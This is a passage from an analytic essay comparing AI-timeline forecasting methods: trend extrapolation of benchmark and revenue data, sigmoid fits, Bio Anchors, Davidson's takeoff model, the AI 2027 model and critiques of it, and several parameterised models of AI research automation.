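Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), on a scale where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have been slightly low for the following year.

They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to extrapolate. OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Even so, the straight-line forecast was only slightly wrong.

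When Ho and colleagues let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Someone who had extended the older slope from the bend would have been 0.34 units too low after a year. At the new pace, that is about six months of progress, the same delay as for the slow time-horizon forecast. The delays match because a forecast that keeps the old slope after the pace doubles falls half a year further behind every year. The September 2024 forecast did better because its data already included a few months of the faster growth.

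Forecasters want to detect a change in a trend early. Ho and colleagues tested how well their method does this on synthetic data with known accelerations. When the pace of all models doubled and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average when there was none. A forecaster who switched to the new slope every time the method reported an acceleration would often do so when the trend had not changed.

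The 2024 acceleration in ECI growth is probably real, since METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. The two series cover many of the same AI models, so they are not independent, but they are based on different tests. ECI growth has also stayed near the faster pace since then, which is why Ajeya Cotra's one-line forecast for the end of 2026 is on track.

Even a steady trend gives a wide range of forecasts over longer periods. Ho and colleagues extend the trend three years, to October 2028, and get an increase of about 1.65 units. By their conversion, the best models would then have a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That range is more than tenfold even on the assumption that the pace won't change again. The forecast still takes little work to maintain, and anyone who keeps up with the scores can fit the trend with and without a recent bend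 and compare the results.

### Revenue

A different approach ignores tests and extends the revenue of AI companies until it is as large as the world economy. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which also gives this method some weight in its overall forecasts, started from about $20 billion a year. Epoch AI's data suggested that revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, it has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes

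ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 ≈ 6.0 years

and so happens around the end of 2031.

Revenue is harder to inflate than benchmark scores, because a company can train a model to do well on a test, but customers pay only for what they find useful. But nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI, and prices can fall while ability rises. The calculation also assumes that sales will keep growing at the same rate until AI accounts for most of the economy, since $100 trillion is close to today's total world output.

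Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks AI could be an exception, because in principle it can do any kind of work. That suggests the industry could become very large, but it doesn't imply that growth will continue at 4.1-fold a year until then, since companies still have to build data centres, find customers and change how they work.

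Suppose the trend is damped, so that each year's growth on a log scale is 90% of the previous year's. Revenue then reaches $100 trillion in autumn 2034, almost three years later than without damping. If each year's growth is instead 80% of the previous year's, revenue levels off near $23 trillion. In the second year, revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first case and 3.1-fold in the second, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in most press reports about AI companies' revenue.

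So far revenue growth has not slowed. The undamped trend would reach about $58 billion by the end of September 2026, and according to press reports OpenAI alone was already above that. But nine months of good agreement are weak support for a six-year forecast, and a forecaster can't use them to work out where the ceiling is.

### When to expect a curve to flatten

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so all of these trends will eventually bend. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Its simplest form is the logistic curve

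h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection point, at which growth stops speeding up. At that point h is exactly half of L. Someone who claims that a logistic curve is at its inflection point today is therefore predicting that the quantity will never more than double again.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, to METR's data and predicted a plateau in the near future. The paper splits AI ability into a base-model component and a reasoning component. It puts the inflection point for base models just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the one for reasoning shortly after the paper's publication in February 2026. The sigmoid had by far the smallest error on past data of the three types of curve the paper compared.

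Scott Alexander attacked the paper a few months later in his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that exponentials end, but argues that forecasters tend to predict the end far too early. For example, in successive United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, the decline slows almost at once, while the real birth rate keeps falling. Similarly, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Both sets of forecasts came from large institutions with specialist staff, and a straight line would have been more accurate.

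Alexander ranks the paper on METR's data first because the next AI model released after the analysis did not follow the paper's curve. Later measurements support him. Between Cotra's forecasts for 2026 and METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May, the longest time horizon more than tripled. A single logistic curve with its inflection point at the start of the year could at most have doubled. The paper's model has two components and is harder to refute with one number, but the plateau it predicts had not appeared by May.

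A good fit to past data was not strong evidence for the plateau, because noise obscures the ceiling, L, until the curve gets near it. Before then, the estimate of L depends on small fluctuations in the last few points. METR's exponential and the sigmoid were also fitted by minimising different measures of error, and according to the paper, the two are not directly comparable.

The paper's more interesting idea is to divide the trend into components. If base models were flattening in late 2024 while reasoning took over, the overall trend was a series of S-shaped curves, each starting before the last one ended. Alexander describes the airspeed record in the same way, with engineers replacing each technology as it approached its limits, as they did when jets replaced propellers. Overall growth can continue as long as new technologies keep arriving. A forecast of a plateau based on two components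 therefore assumes that nobody will invent a third, and no curve fitted to past scores can support that assumption.

Airspeed is also a counterexample to straight-line extrapolation. By Alexander's account, the last technology reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one, and the record still stands. He selected his three examples of forecasts that flattened a trend too early, presenting them as a "hall of fame", and a critic could compile a similar list of trends that people extended for too long. His examples show that respected forecasters can predict the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do.

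For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted t years, a common form of the rule gives the probability that it ends within the next s years as

s / (t + s)

He dates the rise of AI from 2019, which gives t = 7 and a 2/9 (22%) probability that the trend lasts less than two more years. The median is another seven years. If a forecast needs the trend to hold for 14 more years, the same rule gives that only a one-in-three chance.

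The weak point is the starting date. Alexander states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape, and both ECI and METR's time horizons changed pace in 2024. With t = 2, the probability of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so this is not evidence for a plateau. But the forecaster still has to choose a window. Someone who uses the data since 2024 to get a fast doubling time, and the data since 2019 to argue that the trend is long-lived, is being inconsistent about when the trend began.

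The best reply to Alexander is that AI progress is not a complete mystery, so nobody has to rely on Lindy's Law. He concedes this, but demands that people who predict a slowdown name its cause and show that they have done the obvious calculations, such as projecting the growth of data centres.

Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument of this kind in December 2025. He suspected that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. Companies could not keep expanding it that fast once it made up most of their training computation, so he leaned towards expecting progress to return to its older, slower pace at about that time. The argument was sensible, but the slowdown hasn't shown up so far. ECI's top score has risen at least as fast during 2026 as before.

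The slowdown in computing power growth that Whitfill and colleagues modeled is a stronger reason to expect the trend to bend, because it rests on spending projections rather than a guess about training methods. A sceptic who relies on their work would expect the bend in about 2028, and so would have no reason to dispute a straight-line extrapolation that ends in 2027.

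## The record of detailed models of AI timelines

To predict when a trend will change direction, a forecaster has to model its causes. Three detailed models of AI timelines, from 2020, 2023 and April 2025, are now old enough to compare with later events. Each model's predicted date has since moved by several years because of new data or a rebuilt model.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called Bio Anchors, is 169 pages long. It estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

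Cotra began with the computation needed to train transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations. Nobody had a comparable figure for transformative AI, so she based several guesses on biology. For some, she started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. For another, she added up the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She then weighted the guesses and combined them.

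Cotra then projected how much companies would spend on a training run and how fast the price of computing would fall, which together give the computation they could buy. She multiplied this by the expected gains from better algorithms to get effective compute. The forecast date is the year when affordable effective compute reaches the required amount. The median was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

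In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reassessed Cotra's report. He also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of detailed models. He finds that most of the inputs held up. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. He also finds that the biological guesses did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the predicted date. Alexander can't tell whether that was good design or luck.

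Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data put them at 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, the model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

A short calculation gives the effect on the date. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, covering it takes

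12 / log₁₀ g

years. The table counts from 2020 and replaces Cotra's inputs one at a time.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Later figure for computing only | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Later figure for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Later figures for both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's model let growth slow over the decades, which is one reason her median was later than 2042. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the dates. Correcting the algorithmic input alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error.

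Cotra took that input mainly from one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one but could not do so with transformative AI. With the unadjusted 68%, the calculation above gives 2038, so her adjustment added nearly four years to the date. The paper's low figure added about five years. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, and hard ones.

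Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, praised her for admitting it but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. The value-of-information calculation supports this complaint, since the date was far more sensitive to algorithms than to nematodes. But more research might not have produced a better estimate, because Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure the trend systematically, and it was mostly about other kinds of software.

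Using a wider range for the input would have taken less work than finding a better estimate. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used a single value for algorithmic efficiency when it should have used a distribution. The report put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those forecasters now typically give, and a range that reflected the uncertainty about algorithms would have raised that figure.

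Some critics don't accept that one bad input explains the miss. They argue that an institution that orders a long report tends to get a conclusion that doesn't shock it, even if the writer is sincere. In their view, if Cotra had used 200% for algorithmic progress, she would have found reasons to change some other input and still arrived at a respectable date, because the biological guesses left her plenty of room to do so.

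Recomputing the date can't refute the critics, because the calculation holds the other inputs fixed, and they doubt that those inputs would have stayed fixed. The direction of the errors doesn't settle the question either. Alexander notes that the smaller errors also made the date later, but steering towards a safe answer and ordinary caution would both have that effect. If the critics are right, extra research on algorithms would have been wasted. A forecaster can reduce the risk of steering with almost no extra work by choosing the inputs before looking at the output. The AI Futures Project tried to do this in August 2026 and admitted to one exception.

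Another objection is that Bio Anchors is structurally wrong to count only the computation used in training, because reasoning models also improve by using more computation when they answer. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander agrees that the trend changed in 2024 but considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One defender of Cotra estimates the gain from reasoning at about two years of progress. An error of that size is small in a forecast that may be off by twenty years, but it would be serious in a forecast for 2030.

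### The Full Takeoff Model

Bio Anchors does not model AI speeding up AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which adds this feedback. The model divides work, including research on AI software and hardware, into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of these tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further.

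The most important new parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude, with another two to get from 1% to 20%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicted that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to 100%, weighted by economic value, and would become far better than humans within another year.

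With Davidson's settings, the model projected full automation in about 2040. In 2025 John Crox kept the equations and replaced the inputs. Entering Epoch AI's figures for growth in computing power and improvement in algorithms moved the date to late 2034.

Crox also re-estimated the computation needed for full automation. Davidson's model had required about 10³⁶ operations, a figure derived from the biological anchors. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's gap to work out how much more computation the rest would take. This lowered the requirement to 2 × 10³² operations, which on its own moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. After allowing for limits on spending and a range of scenarios, Crox arrived at an average of 2030.

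A rerun like this helps to separate stale inputs from structural error:

actual date − forecast date = (rerun date − forecast date) + (actual date − rerun date)

The first bracket is the error due to inputs that were wrong or out of date. The second is the structural error, if the new inputs are right. Growth rates alone account for more than five years in the first bracket, and anyone could have updated them every year. The new starting point is harder to classify, but it is closer to a repair of the model than to a routine update, because it replaces an argument from biology with a judgement about existing AI systems, for which Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

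Nobody can measure the error in the model's forecast of full automation until full automation happens. The AI Futures Project says that updated versions of the model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Updating the inputs therefore brings the model into line with other recent forecasts, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

Updating the Full Takeoff Model took less work than building a new model, but it was not trivial. The website that runs it is poorly suited to fine adjustments, so Crox did part of the work in spreadsheets. The spreadsheets left out most of the feedback from AI to research, which was the main reason for having the model, and he had to add some of it back by hand.

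### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, defined as an AI that matches a leading company's best programmer, runs 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon, then 15 minutes, using an assumed initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic put the time horizon of a superhuman coder at a month and a half of work, and Lifland put it at ten years. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about the same to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI speeding up research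 along the way.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the roughly 300 lines of code. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, objected most strongly to the faster curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

This stays below T₀/α for any n. With a T₀ of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, that limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value.

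This makes the forecast less sensitive to how far AI has to improve. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder is about 10 doublings away from 15 minutes and Lifland's is about 16. On the faster curve, those take 29 and 37 months, so thresholds that differ by a factor of 80 give dates only eight months apart. With a constant doubling time, the dates would be 28 months apart. When one Reddit user set the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The forecasters had given no uncertainty range for the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, although it mattered more than almost anything else in the model.

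titotal also found little empirical validation. Run backwards, the model implied that AI was progressing about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%. This backtest needed no new data, but the forecasters had not run it.

The forecasters preferred a more elaborate method. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then extended time horizons from there and added estimates for several remaining gaps in ability. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but their code never used the fit. They had entered the date by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the fit's range. Readers were therefore likely to think the forecast was based on more data than it was.

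To show how little the METR data constrained the answer, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, without endorsing any of them. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the two thresholds.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
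| Fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have since proved wrong. In May 2026 the longest measured 80% time horizon was about 3 hours, while Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours. But a year of new data hasn't shown whether the doubling time is shrinking. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025 and ignoring help from AI, the faster-than-exponential curve gives 2.9 hours after 14 months, and a constant doubling time gives 2.2 hours. The measured value was 3.1 hours, but the two predictions differ by less than half a doubling, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. titotal was right that the faster-than-exponential curve had little support.

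### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted several of the criticisms, agreed that RE-Bench could perhaps be dropped, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He also conceded that a graph the team had shared did not represent the model well.

He did not change his position on the main question, whether to model causes that lack data. He argued that validating more of the model would require leaving out factors that clearly matter. He also defended the faster curve for very long tasks, arguing that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He considered the model the "least bad" one available given the limited time, and publishing it let other people see the reasoning and correct it.

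The argument for publishing is the strongest part of the reply, because publishing had just exposed problems that reviewers missed. Many people had reviewed drafts of the scenario, but almost none had looked at the timelines write-up, and nobody had raised titotal's points. The code was public, which let a stranger find the problems in their spare time.

Calling the detailed model "least bad" is a weaker defence. Someone who has to use a model should use the best one available, but they still won't know how far to trust it. One reader objected that if the result depends heavily on parameters chosen by intuition, the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand. METR's straight-line trend was also available at the time, and nobody had shown that the detailed model would predict better than it.

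The AI 2027 team estimated that its timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The scenario's dates came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. His median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, but the team kept the original dates because pushing the story back a year would have taken a lot of work without changing its message. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he sees value in working out a specific story even when that story is unlikely.

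### The replacement and its reversal

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. With median parameter values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031, three to five years later. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

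| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a cause | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the change came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old values implied. Most of the rest came from revisions to the model, such as adding the diminishing returns to software research that the old version had ignored.

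Lifland had partly anticipated the correction. The old model gave him a median of December 2028, but he had set his own at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. That adjustment took little work and moved his forecast in the same direction as months of remodelling later did.

The correction looks less convincing a year later. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for coding automation earlier by more than a year. In November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone than automated coding, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the old model, despite its errors, gave more accurate dates than its replacement. Its overestimate of how much AI would speed up research may have made up for causes of faster progress that both versions missed.

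This doesn't vindicate the old model, because the outcome is still unknown and the November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks many forecasters are now catching up on evidence they should have taken into account months ago. Still, Lifland's longer date looked like good judgement in December 2025 and like a step in the wrong direction by November 2026, which is a reason not to judge a forecast by the one that follows it.

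### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains numerical predictions for dates that have already passed, so readers can check it without waiting for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each prediction. If a measure had made half the predicted progress by the predicted date, its pace was 50%. The average pace for 2025 was about 65%.

The results behind this average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than leading companies did in the scenario.

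The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. That gives 58% to 66%.

Some of the paces depend on what counts as the prediction. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the team had shared and titotal had criticised. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, because METR's first trial of AI coding tools had not come out yet. By the end of the year, its estimate of the speed-up was about the same as its original estimate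 for the start of the year. This counts as slow progress in the grading, although much of the shortfall is a correction to the baseline.

By August 2026 the overall figure had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method. Part of the rise may reflect the choice of measures, because the team had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the very low SWE-bench result. If the pace stays constant, the published averages, which range from 58% to 90%, imply full coding automation between March 2027 and April 2028. A 13-month spread is good for a forecast of this kind, and updating it requires only a spreadsheet.

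A pace figure can show whether the scenario was roughly right about how fast certain measures would change over a year or so. It can't validate the timelines model, because the team developed the model and the scenario in parallel and used the model mainly as a check. It is also little help in judging whether a detailed scenario was needed, since simply extending the trends in revenue and time horizons might have scored just as well.

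The grading can't yet test the scenario's most important claim, that AI will go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations keep the scenario's order of events and change only the speed. AI was contributing little to its own development in 2025, so that year's measures provide almost no evidence about what happens once it contributes a lot.

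The first evidence of that kind came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The average pace in August had still been behind it.

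## Forecasting the automation of AI development with 33, 8 and 3 parameters

Between December 2025 and August 2026, forecasters published three models of when AI will take over AI development. By Thomas Kwa's count, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. His own model has 8, and the AI Futures Project's uplift model has 3. All three forecast roughly the same event, so comparing them gives some idea of how useful the extra parameters are.

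### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project divides the automation of AI development into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. One milestone in this stage is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually every cognitive task is twice their lead over the median professional.

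The same equations apply in all three stages, and they form a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. By default this share follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at some finite level of effective compute.
2. Human coders and AI together supply coding labour. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones that AI can't do hold up the rest. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, and four times as many get about twice as much done.
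3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments. The December version sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best in a thousand at 3.7. The taste of AI systems rises with effective compute.
5. The resulting research effort improves the company's algorithms, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

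Kwa needed about an hour with two of the developers before he felt that he had a decent understanding of all this.

Automating coding can speed up research only so far, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The developers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. This wide range suggests that they have little evidence about the size of the speedup.

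Improving research taste can have a larger effect. Suppose that nothing else improves. Software efficiency S, the gain from better algorithms, then grows according to

dS/dt = T × S^(1−β), with T proportional to S^m

where T is research taste, β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and m is the number of doublings of taste that come from one doubling of effective compute. The growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates without any more coders or computing power if m is larger than β. Each doubling of taste takes

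2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Eli Lifland's median values in December were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which means that each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of his simulations m was larger than β and the doublings got faster. Whether the model produces an intelligence explosion therefore depends on which of two similar numbers is larger, and nobody can measure either of them well. Part of the support for the way the model treats taste is a survey of 12 people.

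These extra parameters let the model forecast what happens after AI automates coding. With Lifland's values, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raised these probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. The August version also simulates the training of the company's leading AI model, so the AI Futures Project can estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power.

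Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what follows automation with three main parameters instead of 33. The first is how much faster software progress becomes once AI fully automates AI research, which Forethought puts at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Another determines whether progress then accelerates or slows down, as β and m do in the AI Futures Model. Forethought's model starts at full automation, so a forecast of when that happens has to come from another source.

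### One parameter and 21 years

As Kwa noted for METR, the December model's date for the Automated Coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets.

A rough calculation shows why. One setting requires an Automated Coder to have a time horizon of 125 years, or about 250,000 working hours. Reaching that from one hour takes 18 doublings. These take 99 months if each lasts 5.5 months, but only 47 if the first lasts 5.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. The difference is over four years, and it can be much larger in the full model because computing power and staff grow more slowly in the 2030s, which lengthens any remaining doublings.

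Daniel Kokotajlo tested this with his own parameter values. The model predicted the Automated Coder in 2029 if doublings got easier and in 2034 if they didn't. With a doubling time of about four months, the pace since 2024, it predicted 2030 even if doublings didn't get easier.

The AI Futures Project has a theoretical reason to expect doublings to get easier. If AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, their time horizon must become infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The argument supports an eventual acceleration, but it can't be used to predict when the acceleration will start or how strong it will be.

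Kwa objects that a time horizon of several years is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the question. An AI with a three-year horizon might need as much guidance from a manager as a person does on a three-year project, or much less. He would rather measure how much AI speeds up work than use time horizons.

### Kwa's model

Kwa published his model in February 2026. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

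f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

In the first equation, S is again software efficiency and S′ is its rate of change. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder. The product of the first two factors is research output.

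L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task.

In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E_hac is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The parameter v is the speed of automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

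Kwa calls his inputs basically educated guesses, which he took from other timelines models and from asking people.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Increasing difficulty of software progress (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Total returns to labour and computing power (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
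| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates 100% of the work, and extra output on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks that people still do. But he also let computing power substitute for labour slightly more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which makes the date earlier.

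The model's median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in one part of the note and mid-2032 in another, and Kwa doesn't give the exact date much weight.

Most of this result can be reproduced by hand. According to the second equation, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks, f/(1 − f), grows steadily as long as effective compute does. The middle of Kwa's range for January 2026 is 37.5%, a ratio of 0.6, while 99% automation is a ratio of 99. The ratio therefore has to grow 165-fold. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold, and the time needed is

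(1/v) × ln 165 / ln 13

years. With 1/v at the middle of its range, 2.85, that is 5.7 years, which gives September 2031. This calculation leaves out AI speeding up research, improvements getting harder and the growth of inputs slowing down. Together, those account for only about a year of difference from the full model, probably because they partly cancel.

The date given by the same formula depends more on the guess for 1/v than on the guess for the present share of automated tasks. Raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 moves the date from the end of 2028 to spring 2034, while raising the share from 25% to 50% changes it by little more than a year.

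Kwa's sensitivity analysis of the full model also found that slow automation and a high β delay the date most, while the other parameters have modest effects. A β of 0.9 still gives 2034, and slow automation alone delays the date to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. A date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Labour's share of the returns matters little because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model, so progress is fast whichever counts for more.

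Kwa ruled out a proper backtest because there was so little automation before 2025, but he sketched a weaker check in a discussion of the note. He took the AI Futures Project's estimate of uplift in early 2026 to be 1.6, which in his model means that AI could do 37.5% of tasks. He then supposed that the share had been at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks would then have grown from 0.25 to 0.6 in a year. At that growth rate, it would reach 99, meaning 99% of tasks automated, in late 2031.

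A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the website was out of date and the estimate should have been 1.8. Using 1.8 raises the second ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 and brings the date forward to early 2030. An error of 0.2 in one guess about uplift moved the result by 20 months, which is a good reason to get better measurements before trusting this kind of check.

The same person found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast. He drew each uncertain parameter from a triangular distribution, which gives no probability to values outside the chosen range, and he did not vary the growth of labour and computing power. His conservative assumptions don't correct the overconfidence, because they make the predicted date later without widening the range of dates much.

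Another reader criticised Kwa for presenting the removal of an uncertain parameter as an improvement in itself. A precise model can mislead people if reality is uncertain. Kwa answered that modelers shouldn't widen their ranges artificially, and that a gap between a model and its maker's overall view usually comes from factors the model leaves out. That is reasonable as long as readers see both the model's result and the maker's overall view, but his headline date is much easier to remember than a comment under the post.

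Adding parameters doesn't prevent overconfidence either. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### Three parameters for coding uplift

The AI Futures Project published its shortest model in August 2026. It starts from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until the Automated Coder arrives is

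d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

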